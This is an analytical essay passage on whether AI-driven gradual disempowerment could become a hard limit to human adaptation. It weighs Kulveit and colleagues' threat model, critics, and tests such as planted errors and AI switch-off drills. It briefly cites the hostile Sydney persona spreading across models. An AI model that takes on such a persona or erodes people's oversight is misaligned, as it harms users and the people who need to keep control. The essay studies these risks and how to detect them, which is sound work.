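The benefits office has so far met only soft limits, which more officials or better case files would remove if someone paid for them. At a hard limit, no adaptive action could secure the objective, no matter how much anyone spent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the best case that society could reach a hard limit. The paper doesn't use the IPCC's terms, so applying them to its argument is an inference.

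### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer all three deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues suspect it matters more that none of the three can run without people. AI could end this dependence, and people would then also lose much of their deliberate influence, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs achieves little.

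Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and payments for labour about 60%. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, the money would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, there may be no such tasks left for them to move to.

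States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other outside sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages, and used AI for much of its policing, might also be less accountable.

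Customs and ideologies have needed living followers to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limit on harmful ideas weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Even models from other companies can now adopt the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

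### How the loss could become permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not correct one another, because although governments can restrain companies, companies can also influence governments. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers could likewise pay for politics and advertising that favour more replacement, which would make them richer still.

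A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the government for the money, at a time when it no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plan by an AI system to seize power. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but decide very little, which is a limit only for those whose objectives include governing themselves. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

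### Testing the argument against the IPCC's standard

The table sets some of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest against the obstacles they describe.

| Step in the argument | Measure that could interrupt it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their income from work | Tax AI revenue and share the proceeds | Companies lobby against it, and people come to depend on the state |
| The state no longer needs its citizens | Require human oversight of critical decisions | Rival states may gain power by automating |
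| AI produces and spreads most culture | Encourage norms that support human influence | Avoiding AI cuts people off from much of social life |
| Each loss speeds up the others | Coordinate internationally | The more a country gives up, the more it gains by breaking the agreement |

These obstacles are constraints because they make the measures expensive or politically difficult. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but that intervening is currently possible. A limit is soft when options may exist but nobody yet has a workable one, so by their account society has not reached a hard limit.

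The comparison with rentier states doesn't establish a hard limit either. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens little say but pay for generous public services. These cases suggest that citizens of a state with outside income may lack influence, but that neither this nor poverty is inevitable. They are weak evidence about AI, though, because Norway and the Gulf states, like every state so far, still need people to run them.

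The claim of permanence comes closest to a hard limit. If people had no income of their own and no role in the courts or the army, and the state could predict and prevent any protest they tried to organise, taxing AI revenue would still be conceivable, but nobody who wanted it could make it happen. This resembles the projection for Boigu Island, where a soft limit becomes hard because nobody acts while they still can.

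Even then, the case would be less certain than it is for heat. Researchers know that some combinations of heat and humidity must kill an unprotected person, because they know which way heat flows. No comparable law makes a state neglect citizens it does not need. Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives, and people sometimes act against their incentives or change them.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to show how recovery could become infeasible. Governments that keep reacting to visible crises lose the economists and analysts who could plan ahead. They then rely more on AI, and their own capacity shrinks further. In Sahoo's simulation, this capacity falls too low to recover after 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it.

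Those numbers come from equations rather than observations of real governments. Sahoo also attributes the infeasibility to cost, because rebuilding expertise would have to compete for money with crises and efficient AI systems. In the IPCC's terms, a limit is soft when an option exists but nobody can afford it. Sahoo also proposes two measures, and the limit is not hard if either would work. One is constitutionally protected budgets for long-term planning, and the other is a rule requiring people to deliberate over some decisions themselves.

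### Limits of amount and limits of speed

The flood wall in the invented coastal town reaches its tipping point after 70 cm of sea-level rise, whether that takes 70 years or 140. A coastal wetland's limit depends on how fast the sea rises, because the wetland traps sediment and grows upward. Pörtner and colleagues have very high confidence that wetlands with enough space protect coasts from storms and rising seas until the sea rises faster than the wetlands can build up sediment.

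A marsh that falls behind does not drown at once, because it usually has some height to spare. If it can lose *E* millimetres of height relative to the sea, the sea rises by *r* millimetres a year and the marsh grows by *b*, it lasts for

*T* = *E* / (*r* − *b*)

years. If *r* is no greater than *b*, it lasts indefinitely. The table assumes a marsh with 300 mm to spare that grows by 5 mm a year.

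| Sea-level rise per year | How long the marsh lasts | Total sea-level rise by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | Indefinitely | No limit |
| 6 mm | 300 years | 1.8 m |
| 10 mm | 60 years | 0.6 m |
| 20 mm | 20 years | 0.4 m |

The same marsh can survive a rise of more than a metre or drown after 40 cm, depending on how fast the water rises. Its limit is therefore a rate of rise, unlike the wall's, which is a height. Real marshes are more complicated, partly because frequent flooding can make them grow faster.

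The speed at which institutions change can also be a limit. In *From barriers to limits to climate change adaptation*, Barnett, Evans and colleagues (2015) compared six Australian cases, including ski resorts, wetlands and small inland towns. They found that the institutions governing natural resources resist change because past decisions shape present ones. This resistance becomes a limit when it makes adaptation slower than the change in climate. Their evidence comes mostly from earlier research, workshops and 5 to 36 interviews per case. It is better suited to identifying this mechanism than to measuring how fast institutions change.

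The ski resorts may face both kinds of limit. They need water to make artificial snow, but other users want it too, and Barnett and colleagues doubt that the resorts have the money or political influence to get enough. New rules for sharing water might solve that problem if they came in time. But snowmaking also needs cold, fairly dry nights, which the projected warming would eliminate however quickly institutions changed.

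Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, similarly argues that technology cannot keep reducing the energy needed for production forever, because every economic activity needs some energy. Pueyo adds that people and institutions have a limited capacity to react to ever faster innovation, which is a limit on speed rather than amount. The paper's equations describe only energy use, so they give no figure for how fast is too fast.

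Slowing AI enough can remove a limit on how fast society can adjust, but if the limit is on how much change society can adjust to, slowing AI only gives people longer to prepare or to decide to stop. Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment even if AI improves in small steps, so their claim is mainly about the amount of change. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, likewise assumes that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. He still considers a catastrophe plausible, because several harms, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth, could make one another worse.

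### Doubling times, laws and training

METR's finding that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months suggests that institutions may be close to a limit on how fast they can adjust. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. At the current pace, time horizons would double nearly 11 times during a legislative process of that length. In the two years the benefits office takes to train one caseworker, they would double almost seven times, growing about a hundredfold.

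Extending the trend quickly produces absurd figures. An American doctor spends at least seven years in medical school and hospital training, long enough for about 23 doublings, which would multiply the length of tasks by more than eight million. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, or what a task that took a person millions of times longer would be.

The comparison is also weak evidence about whether people can adjust. METR measures what models can do, mostly on software tasks, and the benefits office may hand over work much faster or more slowly than models improve. The law also doesn't have to change with each doubling. A rule that an official must understand every appeal means the same thing however capable the AI becomes, though it may get harder to follow.

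Institutions can also move faster than their slowest procedures. European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, while the bill was still under negotiation. Italy's data protection authority intervened against ChatGPT about four months after the chatbot's release, because it could use an existing law. Broad laws and regulators with standing powers may therefore let a country react much faster than it can pass a new law.

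An assessor looking for a limit of speed would have to compare a particular change with the response it calls for. If the office's appeals double in one year and a new official needs two years of training, the office will fall behind for at least a year unless it starts training early or finds another remedy. That would be true whether AI time horizons doubled every three months or every three years.

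### Anthropic's six-week delay

AI companies can directly slow the development of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the announced training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). It estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate's accuracy depends on the group's forecasting model, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep developing ideas for the next AI model while they wait, and its competitors do not have to wait at all. Even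 a full six weeks would be only about two fifths of the time METR's time horizon takes to double.

The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic, because its engineers can do a lot of security work in six weeks, but it does much less for the rest of society. Two or three days would make no difference to an office that needs two years to train a caseworker.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This could matter more to outsiders, because an institution has to adjust to the AI that people around it can use. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. These steps would slow one company, and people would gain much less time to adjust if they could get similar models elsewhere.

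All of this is mitigation, whereas an institution that waits a year before using an available model is adapting.

### One firm and a coalition of states

Kulveit and colleagues expect anyone who holds back on using AI to lose out to competitors. Suppose an insurer makes a 4% profit on each policy, and having people check its AI's decisions would cost 6%. If it is the only insurer that pays for the checks, it either loses money or raises its prices and loses customers. For this insurer, the limit may be absolute, because nothing it can do alone would keep people in charge without putting it out of business.

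A law could remove this limit by requiring all insurers to pay for the checks. They could then all raise their prices by a similar amount without losing customers to one another, and policyholders would bear the cost. US rules on pilot training work the same way.

The law would not help much if foreign insurers could sell cheaper policies in the same country. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem among countries. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries whose citizens have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. Joint action therefore has to include most of the competitors.

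It is therefore misleading to call a limit hard without saying for whom. Competition may leave one firm with no options, one country with a few that have serious drawbacks, and a large coalition of countries with several. Likewise with climate change, the people of Boigu cannot stop the sea from rising, but the countries that produce most emissions could slow it.

A coalition could adapt to AI by agreeing that people must check certain decisions, or mitigate the risk by agreeing not to build certain systems. A society might therefore have a hard limit to adaptation at some level of AI capability and still be able to stay below that level. Similarly, the world can still keep warming below 3°C, the level by which Pörtner and colleagues project hard limits for some water management measures in parts of Europe.

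Agreements of either kind are hard to keep because the more useful AI becomes, the more each member could gain by breaking them. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues consider most rules that restrict AI's influence to be stopgaps. But some large group could in principle lift the restriction that competition imposes, so competition alone does not create a hard limit for humanity as a whole.

### Whether AI can outrun society

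Some researchers doubt that AI will change society faster than people can adjust. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years.

Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because new methods have to become useful products, organisations then have to adopt them, and there is a limit to how fast each stage can happen. They also expect people to remain in control of AI, and controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs. This is their median expectation,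 and they do not put a probability on it.

The figures on AI use at work partly support them. Years after capable chatbots became widely available, most American employees do not use AI every day. But adoption has been much faster in software, and an organisation can adopt AI before it makes the changes that would protect people. The benefits office could sign a contract in a month and then need two years to train people to check the results. Slow adoption prevents a limit of speed only if organisations put safeguards in place at least as quickly as they adopt AI.

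Slow adoption also does not rule out the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could take decades. They disagree more fundamentally with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people and organisations to keep control of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that do not. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review fell behind as output grew. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' view only weakly, because the company's managers could have reversed the policy.

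Kapoor and colleagues do not think institutions will adjust by themselves. They want serious reforms and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to protecting the status quo for its own sake. Their position is therefore compatible with soft limits.

### Whether people are getting better at adapting

A more optimistic argument is that progress makes societies better at adapting. In 1965, the writer Alvin Toffler coined the term "future shock" for the disorientation he expected from ever faster change. Technology has advanced enormously since then, and most people have coped. Scientists now detect many dangers early, as they did with damage to the ozone layer. News of these dangers spreads at once, and factories and transport networks can respond on a scale that was once impossible.

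Two poisons that destroyed factory workers' jaws illustrate the improvement. Manufacturers began using white phosphorus in matches around 1830, and governments took about 80 years to ban it widely. Radium paint, which made watch dials glow, came into use in the 1910s and was gone within 50 or 60 years. On this evidence, society responded in about a third less time the second time. But two cases chosen to make a point cannot establish a trend, and even the faster response took decades.

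The argument is strongest against the assumption that the speed of adaptation is fixed. If *b* in the marsh formula grows along with *r*, the marsh may never drown. AI could speed up adaptation by helping regulators read reports, test products and draft rules, much as it could help people check its output.

Past gains in society's ability to adapt are weaker evidence that it could adjust to gradual disempowerment. Those gains came while economies and states still needed people, so governments and companies had reasons to use them for people's benefit. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when those reasons disappear. A highly capable society could then adapt very quickly in pursuit of goals that don't benefit people.

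### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of how people would respond. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the problem and treat society as a fairly passive onlooker. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

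He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of regulation and social protection than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over its companies. The loss of influence might therefore go far in one place and stall in another, which makes a single, permanent global outcome less plausible.

Jedlička's own idea of a "social singularity" goes further. People who expect AI to reach some dramatic threshold may react so strongly that they redirect or stop its development before it gets there. A prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it. This makes limits harder to assess, because a convincing warning that society has no options for adapting may lead people to create some.

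The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and culture could restrain one another, and explain why they expect this to fail. But they say much less about strikes, protest movements and political conflict. Jedlička is right that anyone who claims permanence has to rule these out, and that would include an assessor who wanted to call the limit hard.

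Resistance does not always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, and that control over AI could still be lost for good. The outcome also depends a lot on when people resist. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when the studios still needed them to write.

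## What would count as evidence that a limit has been reached

The IPCC defines a limit to adaptation but gives no procedure for testing whether someone has reached one. The following test is an inference from the definition, with the benefits office as the example. An assessor would have to:

1. Name the actor and its objective. The office wants its officials to understand the appeals they decide.
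2. Fix the intolerable level before measuring anything, including how long the actor will put up with it. The office might choose more than 2% of appeals for longer than six months.
3. Show that the actor tried the practicable measures or had good reason to rule them out. A salary bill that exceeds the budget is a good reason, but a manager's hunch that nobody would apply is not.
4. Show that the objective still failed once those measures had had time to work.

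If the assessor skips the second step, an office that misses its 2% target can decide afterwards that 5% was always acceptable.

To call the limit soft, the assessor also has to identify a constraint whose removal would make the objective achievable again. The best evidence comes from removing that constraint on a small scale. The office could borrow two trained officials for a month and see whether each gets through about ten appeals, the number it expects from its figures.

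Showing that a limit is hard takes much more evidence. The assessor has to show that no available or foreseeable measure could secure the objective, and explain why new techniques would not change that. For heat, the explanation is that heat flows from warmer things to cooler ones. The closest counterpart in AI delegation may be speed. Trading software can react to a price change in under a thousandth of a second, while a person needs about a fifth of a second. No training or tool will let a bank trade at full speed while a person approves every trade. But the limit would disappear if the bank accepted slower trading.

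### Evidence that falls short

High adoption of AI doesn't by itself show that a limit has been reached, because a company that uses AI for 90% of its work may still be meeting all its objectives. Estimates of how much of a job AI could do are also incomplete evidence. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that they measure technical feasibility, but not what workers want or how prepared they are. It describes an attempt to fill part of this gap, an audit of 844 tasks that surveyed 1,500 workers on how much human involvement they preferred.

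Opinion polls help with the second step, since only people can say what they find intolerable. They are weaker evidence of failure, because people may be worried while they still have plenty of options, or content while they are losing something they value. Sharma and colleagues found, for example, that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement.

A single incident is usually not enough to show that a limit has been reached. If an official approves an absurd decision, the office may be at a limit, or the official may have made an isolated mistake. The assessor needs to know whether such mistakes continue after the office responds. The exception is an objective that a single failure would defeat, such as never launching a nuclear weapon by mistake.

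Constraints are easy to list, but a list of them doesn't show that a limit has been reached. An office can be short of money, skill and time and still decide every appeal properly. About three quarters of the climate papers in which Thomas and colleagues found constraints or limits did not link constraints to limits.

### How easily American workers could change jobs

Measures of adaptive capacity look more promising because they try to estimate how well people would cope. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, constructed one for people who might lose their jobs to AI. It covers 356 occupations and 95.9% of the US workforce, and combines four things with equal weight:

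- the savings people could draw on quickly, minus unsecured debts
- how closely an occupation's skills match those of other occupations, especially growing ones
- how dense the job markets are where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce, were in highly exposed occupations that ranked in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, many of them secretaries and clerks. People who interview applicants for government programmes, the nearest real counterpart to the benefits office's caseworkers, ranked above only 18% of American workers for adaptive capacity.

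These results are most useful for deciding where to look first for a limit, and they don't show that anyone has reached one. The score is a ranking, so a quarter of workers will always be in the bottom quarter, whether all of them would find a new job within a month or none would. Manning and Aguirre also say that their index cannot predict who will lose a job. It is based on how people fared after earlier job losses, which may be a poor guide if AI reshapes the whole economy. For example, many former clerks might apply for the same childcare jobs, or skills that are useful in many occupations today might become redundant because of AI.

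*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) comes closer to the evidence the third step requires, because it studies people who tried to adapt. It evaluates retraining under a federal programme and finds that success depended on people's previous occupation, local job market and age, among other things. Apprenticeships and other employer-led training were most strongly associated with success. But the findings concern computerisation in general, and the paper calls for experiments to establish what the training itself achieves.

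### Mistaking a lag for a limit

Suppose the benefits office hires seven trainee officials, who need two years of training. Until they finish, the office will still decide 800 of its 2,000 appeals a year without anyone having understood them. After that, its 17 officials can handle 2,040 appeals a year, which is enough for all of them. An assessor who visited in the first year and declared a limit would be wrong, because the shortfall would end once the trainees were ready.

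To avoid this error, the assessor has to ask whether a response is under way and whether it will be large enough when it arrives. If appeals grow by 10% a year, there will be 2,420 after two years. The 17 officials will then be unable to give 380 of them, about 16%, proper attention, so the office's problem is more than a lag.

Managers can also describe any failure as a lag, so the test needs a time limit. A delay that the office can tolerate may be too long for a claimant whose appeal comes up in the first year.

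The curl project shows that a problem with AI that looks permanent can disappear within months. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because of worthless AI-written reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that these reports have been practically gone since the spring, but that the maintainers now have to deal with a flood of mostly accurate ones.

### Missing a limit because the objective changed

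An assessor can also miss a limit that has been reached if someone has quietly lowered the objective. For example, an office that redefines "understanding" an appeal as reading its summary will report excellent results even if its staff can no longer understand the appeals themselves.

curl has also changed a standard, but its maintainers did so openly. They are gradually raising the bar for calling a problem a low-severity vulnerability instead of an ordinary bug. On 5 November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says they confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. That is 80%, compared with an average of about 43% of reports earlier in the year. Stenberg thinks the scanner is far too eager to call things vulnerabilities, but the higher bar probably explains some of the difference.

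Because Stenberg disclosed the change, readers can allow for it. If the maintainers had not disclosed it, a fall in confirmed vulnerabilities could have looked like an improvement in the software. An assessor who suspects a hidden change can judge a sample of recent cases by the old standard.

### Switching the AI off

A planned period without AI tests fallback capacity directly. The assessor measures the quality of the work, how much of it people complete, and how long they take to return to an acceptable level.

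Suppose 60 of the benefits office's 770 weekly claims are urgent, and the office has agreed that no urgent claim may wait more than two weeks. It switches off the AI and puts its eight remaining caseworkers on the urgent claims. Together, they could decide 77 a week at full speed, but they are out of practice and start at 60% of that.

| Week without AI | Urgent claims waiting or arriving | Claims the caseworkers can decide | Left at the end of the week |
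|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 46 | 14 |
| 2 | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| 3 | 72 | 77 | 0 |

The office recovers in three weeks, and it passes if its decisions are also good enough. It would fail badly if its objective covered all 770 claims, even with every caseworker back at full speed. The exercise therefore also helps to identify the constraint by separating a loss of skill, which practice can repair, from a shortage of people.

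The Norwegian colonoscopy trial was a planned withdrawal of this kind, though it tested 13 doctors rather than a whole hospital. Companies rehearse other failures similarly. Since 2006, Google has run exercises in which staff disable systems to find out whether the rest of the company can cope.

A test can easily be too gentle. If the office announces the date months ahead, managers can bring back retired caseworkers. If only one team loses its AI, that team can ask the others for help, which it could not do in a real outage. But an unannounced test of the whole office would put claimants at risk. A reasonable compromise is to begin with one team, forbid outside help, and compare its results with those of a similar team that still has AI.

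### Planting errors

Planted errors test whether people who check AI output catch its mistakes. Suppose the benefits office mixes 100 closed cases into its officials' work, each with an AI recommendation that contains a known, serious error. The office has decided in advance that officials must catch at least 80 of the errors, but they catch 62.

The 95% confidence interval for the officials' true detection rate runs from about 52 to 71%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the office had run a smaller test, with 20 planted errors and 13 caught, the interval would have run from about 43 to 82%, and the office could not have ruled out that officials were meeting the standard.

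The result shows that checking has failed, but not yet that the office has reached a limit. The office could repeat the exercise and give officials twice as long per case. If they then caught 90 of 100 new errors, with an interval of about 83 to 94%, time would be the constraint. If the office could not spare that time and nothing else worked, the limit would be soft. If officials still caught only about 62 of 100 with more time, full files and better training, the assessor would have to look for another explanation.

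Airports already use this method, with software that adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Medical journals have tried it too. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues reported that they had sent BMJ reviewers papers containing nine major errors each. The reviewers found fewer than three on average in the first paper. That was long before AI could write a convincing paper, so a low catch rate today does not by itself show that AI has made checking worse. The benefits office should find out whether its officials ever caught 80% of errors before it demands that rate.

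People also search better when there is more to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A test that contains far more errors than real work does will therefore overstate how well checkers perform. If the office plants just one error per 100 cases, it needs 10,000 cases to plant 100 errors. It handles that many claims in three months, but that many appeals would take five years, so for appeals it may have to accept a less realistic test with more frequent errors.

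The checkers should know that such tests take place, though not when. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, without asking them first. When this came out in 2021, a senior maintainer banned the university from contributing.

### Five cases

The table applies the test to cases where some evidence already exists, and to democratic control. The objectives are partly inferred, because the people involved seldom wrote them down.

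| Case | Objective | What people tried | Whether the objective still failed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review at the company that He and colleagues studied | Catch bad changes before release | AI reviewers | No sign of it: people reviewed a smaller share, but reversals did not increase | No limit shown |
| arXiv moderation | Have people look at every paper without long delays | Stricter entry rules, bans, a monthly cap | Partly: good papers can wait days or weeks | Possible soft limit, with moderators' time as the constraint |
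| curl's bounty | Pay for reports of security holes without swamping the maintainers | A disclosure form, bans, public shaming | Yes: the project ended the bounty | Probable soft limit in January 2026 |
| Colonoscopy in Poland | Doctors find adenomas as often without AI as they used to | No countermeasure that the study reports | Perhaps: detection fell, but the doctors were also busier | No limit shown |
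| Democratic control | Citizens and their representatives decide how the country is run | Few of the proposed measures | Nobody has agreed on what failure would look like | Too early to test |

There is no evidence that anyone fixed an intolerable level in advance in any of these cases, so none fully passes the test. The bounty comes closest, because the maintainers tried several remedies before closing it. They also made mistakes, such as moving security reports to a different website when they closed the bounty. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to the old one from 1 March. More people to sort the reports might have saved the bounty, which suggests a soft limit.

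curl may since have reached another one. The project used to handle all vulnerability reports in private, so that attackers would not learn of a hole before there was a fix. In October, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) put the work at hours to days per report. At four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full time.

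This could still turn out to be a lag rather than a limit, if AI tools are finding old flaws that will eventually run out. Stenberg does not expect relief within the next several months, and notes that AI tools can try an almost infinite number of combinations of curl's options. Most of those combinations will never matter to a real user, but each report takes somebody's time.

The indices that Juhola and colleagues suggest might not show a loss of democratic control, because they could stay high while elected representatives approved whatever an AI system drafted for them. With a parliament's consent, an assessor could test this more directly by putting known mistakes into AI-written briefings for a committee and seeing whether members or their staff noticed before a mock vote. That would test only one part of democratic control, but it would produce a number that the parliament could compare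 with a standard set beforehand.

### What each finding would justify

Waiting for complete proof before doing anything would be a mistake, because by the time the benefits office fails a test of its fallback capacity, it may have no caseworkers left to teach new ones. Weaker evidence, such as a steady fall in the share of appeals that officials understand, is enough to justify cheap, reversible steps like pausing redundancies. Abandoning the objective requires much stronger evidence, because that decision may be impossible to undo.

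If the limit is soft, the first response should be to relieve the constraint the test identified. That means money for officials in the case of the office, and more people who can judge a report in the case of curl.

Slowing the source of a problem makes sense when relief will come too late, or when the limit is hard. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026), he says that AI now helps them send reports faster than he can read them. He insists on verifying everything himself, so he cannot hire someone else to do it. He will therefore ignore reports sent after 25 November until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question. A random sample suggested that the vast majority of recent reports were repeats, so the pause may give him time to eliminate much of the extra work.

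arXiv's cap is a similar attempt to slow the flow, but its effect is unclear so far. Submissions rose to about 42,000 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, though, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Without the cap, it might have risen more.

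Knuth and arXiv can slow only what reaches them. Slowing AI itself would affect far more people, so justifying it would require evidence about objectives that many of them share, not just evidence that one office is overloaded.

The remaining response is to change the objective openly. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a hole, which puts curl's users at more risk, so the more serious vulnerabilities will stay private. The benefits office could likewise decide that officials need to understand only the appeals that depend on disputed facts. It would have to publish the old and new objectives together, say which claimants would bear the added risk, and hear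 from those claimants before the council voted.
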